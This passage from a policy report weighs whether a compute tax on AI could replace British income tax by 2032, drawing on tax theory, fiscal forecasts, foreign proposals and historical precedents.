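Steering also makes Blomfield's prediction less likely to come true. If the firm keeps its accountant because of the tax, the government collects no compute tax on the software but still collects income tax and National Insurance on the accountant's salary. The more jobs a compute tax saves, the less money it raises and the longer income tax lasts. Korinek and Stiglitz also find that steering becomes less useful once labour has lost most of its value, and that the government should then concentrate on redistribution.

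A third argument is that real governments can't meet the conditions of Diamond and Mirrlees's proof. Suppose the paralegal can't find another job because of the minimum wage or a shortage of vacancies. If a compute tax leads the firm to keep the paralegal, it saves £80 of computing by using labour that would otherwise be wasted. Voters might also reject VAT of 32 per cent. Korinek and Lockwood show that when a government can't raise its tax on spending any further, some tax on capital becomes worthwhile.

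Their reason is that the damage from a tax grows roughly with the square of its rate. As a rule of thumb, if a 10 per cent rise in price reduces use by 10 per cent, a 10 per cent tax wastes about 5p for every pound it raises, a 20 per cent tax about 10p and a 100 per cent tax about 50p. This supports adding a small compute tax to Britain's existing taxes much more than it supports a compute tax big enough to replace income tax.

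### Who gains from a compute tax

Growiec and colleagues judge these taxes by their effect on inequality. In their survey of policies, a tax on compute and other capital keeps inequality lower for good, even after AI can do every essential task, if the government shares the revenue equally. They expect a token tax to reduce inequality only for a while, because machines become scarce and software plentiful.

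The benefit of taxing compute depends on what the government does with the money. If one person in a group of ten owns all the chips and earns £1 million from them, a 40 per cent tax shared equally gives each person £40,000 and leaves the owner with £640,000, 16 times as much as each of the others. If the income from chips doubles and the payments double with it, the ratio stays at 16. If the income doubles but the payments stay at £40,000, and the government cuts the tax rate to match, the ratio rises to 41. Growiec and colleagues therefore want the payments to grow in line with income from capital. They also find that spending the money on wage subsidies would reduce inequality by less than the payments would, and that spending it on AI subsidies would increase inequality.

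Growiec and colleagues' conclusion is compatible with Korinek and Lockwood's because the two groups ask different questions. Korinek and Lockwood look for the tax that does the least damage to investment. Growiec and colleagues leave savings and investment decisions out of their framework, so they can't say how many data centres a compute tax would stop from being built, or what rate would be best.

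In the scenario where AI can do only some essential tasks, their framework gives little support to Blomfield's prediction. People move into the jobs AI can't do, which pay well because the whole economy depends on them. Labour's share of income eventually recovers towards its old level, and income tax revenue would recover with it.

### Whether a state would answer to people it doesn't need

A government that depends on income tax has a reason to care whether people have jobs. If it taxed data centres instead, it could balance its budget while most people earned nothing. Irwin and colleagues fear that such a government would lose its incentive to look after citizens, and they compare it with states that depend on oil. They claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, rich countries whose citizens have generous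 public services but lack political power. Their example suggests that a state funded by AI could keep people comfortable without giving them much say in government.

Researchers disagree about whether oil causes this. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for differences in income. He suggested that low taxes and high spending make people less likely to demand a say in government, and that oil money also pays for police and soldiers. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that they did not generally become less democratic as their oil income grew; many oil states were dictatorships before anyone found oil there.

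An experiment in the Democratic Republic of the Congo tested the link between tax and political involvement more directly. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Jonathan Weigel, 2020) studies a campaign to collect property tax in the city of Kananga, where few people had paid it before. The provincial government randomly chose which neighbourhoods to collect from, and people in those neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government. Introducing a tax in a city where few people pay it is very different from abolishing income tax in Britain, but the result supports the idea that people who pay tax expect something in return.

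*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends the argument beyond tax. States have also needed people as workers, soldiers and officials, and people could refuse to do those jobs. A general strike has little effect if machines do the work, and a government with automated police need not worry about officers disobeying orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence this way without any AI system seizing power, because each replacement would seem sensible when it happened.

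Pensioners are a good counterexample. The British state doesn't need their labour, and many receive more from it than they pay, yet governments of both main parties have protected the state pension because pensioners vote. Some critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* also expect AI to help, because people with AI advisers they could trust would see their influence slipping and could use their votes while those still counted. Both replies depend on elections continuing to bind governments. Pensioners have also had the support of their working children, and of soldiers and officials with parents of their own.

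Norway shows that a democracy can survive enormous oil revenue. It had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, as Britain has now. But Norway has never stopped taxing its people, and it still charges income tax and a 25 per cent VAT. It puts the state's oil money into its sovereign wealth fund and aims to spend only about 3 per cent of the fund's value a year.

A compute tax could also make the government dependent on a few companies. Britain has about 40 million income tax payers, and no ordinary one can influence the Treasury by threatening to leave. If five companies paid £365 billion a year in compute tax, each would provide an average of £73 billion.

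Most of the alternatives share this weakness. If the government pays someone £15,000 a year and gets £2,500 back in VAT, it doesn't depend on that person for money. Taxes on profits come mainly from companies. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass new taxes before they lose the incentive to do so, but a later government could stop sharing the proceeds. Growiec and colleagues expect the owners of capital to lobby for cash payments that grow more slowly than their profits. Dividends from shares owned by citizens would be harder to erode, because they would rise with those profits automatically. Parliament could still take the shares, but only by passing a law that took property from every voter.

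## What governments have done, and what would have to happen by 2032

The British government has been raising income tax since Blomfield made his prediction. In the Budget of 28 October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, increased several of its rates. He introduced no tax on AI, chips or data centres, and the Office for Budget Responsibility's forecast includes no revenue from one.

### Britain's October Budget

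Healey did not change the tax rates on wages. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) describes this as rejecting "broad-based tax rises". Instead he added 2 percentage points to the rates on savings interest and rent, on top of the 2-point rise already due in April 2027, which takes them to 24, 44 and 49 per cent. A higher-rate taxpayer who makes £10,000 a year from letting a flat will then owe £4,400, compared with £4,000 now. The OBR expects the extra 2 points to raise about £1 billion a year.

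The government is also investing in the system that collects income tax, which suggests it does not expect the tax to be gone by 2032. From 2029-30, people who file their own returns will pay more of their tax in the year they earn the money. HMRC is recruiting thousands of extra staff to check that people pay what they owe. Ministers also plan to let local areas in England keep some income tax receipts from April 2028.

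The Budget's AI measures are mainly spending. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) counted more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms, including £40 million for a unit to deal with AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. Healey also promised data centres faster electricity connections (Koopman, 2026, *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls*). Founders of some fast-growing companies will pay capital gains tax at only 10 per cent from April 2027. A few days before the Budget, Healey had vowed not to let AI "leave workers behind" (Koopman, 2026, *Healey vows AI will not 'leave workers behind' in £600m Budget package*), but he did not ask AI companies to pay for this through a new tax.

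### The forecast for income tax

The OBR expects income tax to keep growing faster than the economy:

| Financial year | Income tax (£ billion) | Share of GDP | Share of all receipts | People in work (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025-26 | 329.3 | 10.7% | 26.8% | 34.3 |
| 2026-27 | 365.4 | 11.5% | 27.8% | 34.5 |
| 2027-28 | 392.2 | 11.9% | 28.2% | 34.5 |
| 2028-29 | 403.8 | 11.8% | 27.9% | 34.7 |
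| 2029-30 | 426.4 | 12.0% | 28.2% | 35.0 |
| 2030-31 | 444.5 | 12.1% | 28.3% | 35.2 |
| 2031-32 | 463.7 | 12.2% | 28.5% | 35.4 |

For the prediction to be even partly true, income tax would have to fall below a fifth of receipts or stop applying to wages, but the OBR forecasts that income tax's share will rise to 28.5 per cent by 2031-32.

The OBR's forecast includes only a small effect from AI. The OBR assumes that AI will add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth by the end of the period. Even if it added that much in all five years, the economy would be only about 1 per cent larger. The Treasury quotes a higher OECD range of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year. The OBR also expects unemployment to fall to 4.1 per cent in 2031, so it is not forecasting that AI will replace large numbers of workers.

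The OBR looked for signs of AI in recent productivity figures and found little useful evidence. Since late 2024, output per worker in the information and communication sector has grown by 7.6 per cent a year, much faster than before the pandemic. But productivity growth has also picked up in hotels and restaurants, where AI probably makes less difference. In September 2026, 30 per cent of businesses told the ONS that they used some kind of AI, twice the share of two years earlier.

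This forecast is only weak evidence against Blomfield, because nothing in the OBR's past data resembles the change he describes. But the OBR's forecasts of total earnings five years ahead are typically off by about 6 per cent, and if wages halved, the error would be about eight times as large.

### Taxes on AI proposed since April

Several politicians abroad have proposed taxes on AI or data centres since Blomfield's interview, but none of the main proposals has become law, and none is meant to replace income tax:

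| Sponsor | What the tax would apply to | Estimated yield | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrea Salinas, US | Electricity in data centres above 1 megawatt, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | $1.76 billion a year | Bill in Congress |
| Greg Casar, US | AI companies' tokens or revenue, at a rate tied to unemployment | – | Bill in Congress |
| Ron Wyden, US | Receipts of data-centre operators | – | Proposal |
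| Elizabeth Warren, US | Electricity used by large AI data centres | – | Proposal |
| Bernie Sanders, US | Half the stock of the largest AI companies, once | $7 trillion fund | Bill in Congress |
| David Pocock, Australia | AI data centres, at 5 per cent | A$500 million | Proposal |

The American proposals have different aims. Casar's responds to job losses, and Sanders's is partly meant to give the public a say in how AI companies operate. Wamhoff and colleagues explain that a charge on electricity, such as Warren's, could help pay for the power stations and transmission lines that data centres need. They also describe a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would give the most generous tax deductions for equipment only to data centres that meet environmental and efficiency standards.

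Federal income tax on individuals raised about $2.7 trillion in the 2025 financial year. Salinas's bill would raise less than a tenth of 1 per cent of that. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse. The sponsors can reintroduce their bills, but the bills will need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Trump has talked about replacing income tax with tariffs, which raised about $195 billion in 2025, or 7 per cent of what income tax raised.

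Some American states and cities already tax computing. Maryland introduced a 3 per cent sales tax on data and information-technology services in July 2025 and expected it to raise nearly $500 million a year. Chicago taxes rented computing, including cloud software, and raised the rate from 11 to 15 per cent in January 2026. Both taxes apply to businesses, so they are closer to what Blomfield described than a token tax on private customers would be. But Maryland did not use the money to cut income tax, and the same law added two higher income tax rates for people earning more than $500,000.

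The Australian government has not adopted the levy proposed by Pocock, an independent senator. To raise A$500 million at 5 per cent, the levy would have to apply to about A$10 billion a year. The yield would be less than 0.2 per cent of what Australians pay in income tax. In October, The Point, a news site run by the Australia Institute think tank, reported that Pocock compared the yield with annual spending on new social and affordable housing through a national fund. The government prefers rules that would make larger data centres cover their own electricity and infrastructure costs. According to the national broadcaster, ABC, these rules will probably not apply to some very large projects already under way.

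The European Union does not seem to have a formal proposal for a compute tax. The European Parliament considered a tax on robots in 2017 and voted against recommending one. All 27 member governments would have to agree to any EU-wide tax.

In Britain the idea has got no further than think tanks and campaign groups, such as the IPPR with its international token tax.

### The South Korean "robot tax"

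In 2017, South Korea reduced a tax break for automation, a change that many articles wrongly call the world's first robot tax. Large companies had been able to subtract 3 per cent of what they spent on automated equipment from their tax bills, and the government cut this to 1 per cent. A company that bought 10 billion won of robots still saved 100 million won in tax, down from 300 million.

South Korea has since moved further from taxing machines. In 2025 its government announced that it would add AI to the technologies that qualify for its largest tax credits.

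### The legal route to abolition

Income tax would be easy to abolish in law, because Parliament has to renew it every year in the Finance Act. ACCA's *Finance Act 2026 published* reports that this year's Act put the 2026-27 rates into effect. If Parliament left income tax out of the Act for 2032-33, nobody would owe any for that year.

National Insurance doesn't expire, so Parliament would have to repeal it. The government would also need a new way to decide who gets a state pension, since people usually need 35 years of National Insurance contributions or credits to get the full amount.

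Scotland sets its own income tax rates and bands for wages, pensions and rent. It can't change the tax-free personal allowance, as Which?'s *Income tax band freeze extended by three years* explains. Parliament in London could end the tax in Scotland, because it imposes the tax and the Scottish Parliament only sets the rates. But the Scottish government gets about £20 billion a year from the tax and would demand the same amount from another source. English mayors could make a similar demand if they begin to receive income tax in 2028.

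Replacing the revenue would be much harder than changing the law. The OBR expects the government to borrow £68 billion in 2031-32. If income tax were abolished and not replaced, borrowing would be £532 billion, or 14 per cent of GDP, almost as much as in the first year of the pandemic. In September 2022 Liz Truss's government announced tax cuts of about £45 billion a year without explaining how it would pay for them. Government borrowing costs jumped, and within a month the government had dropped most of the cuts. Income tax raises about ten times as much as those cuts would have cost, so lenders would have to be confident that a compute tax worked before Parliament could safely abolish it.

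### How long a new tax takes

Britain is already preparing for a decline in fuel duty revenue, since the duty applies to petrol and diesel, which electric cars don't use. The OBR expects this revenue to peak at £27 billion in 2028-29 and then fall by about £2 billion over three years. In November 2025 the government announced a per-mile charge on electric cars, which Herefordshire & Worcestershire Chamber of Commerce's *Autumn Budget 2025 summary* (2025) lists among that year's tax rises. The charge starts in April 2028, nearly two and a half years after the announcement, and should raise a little over £2 billion in 2031-32.

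This seems a good guide to what would happen if AI reduced wages gradually. The government saw years in advance that the old tax would weaken, designed a modest new one and kept both. It has also struggled to make drivers pay more. In 2022 ministers cut fuel duty by 5p a litre, supposedly temporarily, and the government has since postponed the end of the cut five times.

Britain took about two years to set up VAT. The government announced it in March 1971 and began collecting it in April 1973, soon after the country joined the European Economic Community, which required its members to have the tax. VAT completely replaced purchase tax, which applied to goods, and selective employment tax, which employers in service industries paid for each worker. Together, those two taxes had raised roughly a tenth of tax revenue, a much smaller share than income tax raises today.

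The Digital Services Tax took 18 months from announcement to collection. If a compute tax took as long, and the government wanted a year of receipts before it gave up income tax, the latest workable timetable would look roughly like this:

| Date | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| August 2029 at the latest | A general election, won by a party willing to make the change |
| Autumn 2029 | The new government publishes its design and asks for comments |
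| 2030 | Parliament passes the compute tax |
| April 2031 | HMRC begins to collect it |
| Autumn 2031 | The Budget leaves out income tax for 2032-33 |
| 6 April 2032 | The first tax year without income tax begins |

The present government could start abolishing income tax before the next election, which is less than three years away, but nothing in its October Budget suggests it will. If it doesn't, any party that wants to finish by 2032 has to decide before the election. Otherwise it would have to make the largest tax change in modern British history without having put it to voters.

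### Earlier attempts to end income tax

Britain has abolished income tax before. William Pitt introduced it in 1799 to pay for war with France. Parliament dropped it during a short peace in 1802 and brought it back the next year. After the victory at Waterloo, the government wanted to keep the tax at half its wartime rate, but in March 1816 the House of Commons rejected the plan by 238 votes to 201. The tax had been raising about a fifth of the state's revenue.

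The government had no new tax ready, so it relied on duties on goods and on borrowing. The end of the war also allowed it to spend much less. In 1842 the prime minister, Robert Peel, restored income tax at about 3 per cent on incomes above £150 so that he could close a deficit and cut import duties. He asked for the tax for only three years, but Parliament has renewed it ever since.

In 1853 William Gladstone, who was in charge of Britain's budget as Chancellor, published a plan to phase out income tax by 1860. Britain entered the Crimean War the next year, and he doubled the rate instead. Gladstone had allowed seven years for the change, one more than Blomfield.

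The state has since moved some of the burden from income tax to other taxes, sometimes very quickly. In June 1979 the new Chancellor, Geoffrey Howe, raised the standard rate of VAT from 8 to 15 per cent and cut the basic rate of income tax from 33 to 30 per cent. The VAT rise took effect within days of his Budget speech, but it paid for only a small cut in income tax.

Alaska is the best precedent for Blomfield's prediction. Oil began to flow through the state's pipeline in 1977, and three years later the legislature repealed the personal income tax because oil companies were paying the state so much. But Alaska had only about 400,000 people, and they still paid federal income tax. The oil companies also couldn't move the oil field to another state. When oil prices collapsed in 2014, Alaska fell into deficit, and its politicians began to argue about bringing back the income tax.

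Alaska already had oil money when it abolished its income tax. A state without such a windfall has to move more slowly. Mississippi, for example, passed a law in 2025 to phase out its income tax. The rate is 4 per cent in 2026 and falls to 3 per cent in 2030, and further cuts depend on how much revenue the state has.

### What a crisis could change

Britain changed its taxes much faster than this during the Second World War. In April 1940 the government announced purchase tax, a new tax on goods, and shops were charging it by October. The same year it raised the tax on companies' excess wartime profits from 60 to 100 per cent. About 4 million people paid income tax before the war, and more than 12 million did by the end of it. To collect from so many people, in April 1944 the government introduced Pay As You Earn, which made employers deduct the tax from wages. In about six years, the same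 time Blomfield allows, income tax changed from a tax on the better-off to one most workers paid.

On 26 May 2022, after energy prices soared, the British government announced an extra 25 per cent tax on the profits of the few companies that produce North Sea oil and gas. The tax applied from that day, and Parliament passed the law in July. The government could move quickly because these companies already calculated their North Sea profits separately for tax. A percentage tax on the British sales of the largest AI companies could probably start almost as fast, although the companies would first have to separate those sales from the rest of their business. If unemployment were rising by hundreds of thousands a month, Parliament might well pass such a tax within a year.

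But in these emergencies the government added taxes and kept income tax. Mass unemployment caused by AI would put it under the same pressure. It could borrow at first, as it did in 2020, which would give it more time to design a compute tax but no reason to repeal income tax.

Abolishing income tax would also do little for the people who most needed help. If AI took most jobs, those still paying the tax would mainly be people who still had good incomes. Someone who kept a salary of £150,000 would gain about £53,700 a year, while someone who had lost their job to AI and had no other taxable income would gain nothing. A government facing millions of unemployed voters would find it much easier to raise income tax on people who still had high incomes than to abolish it.
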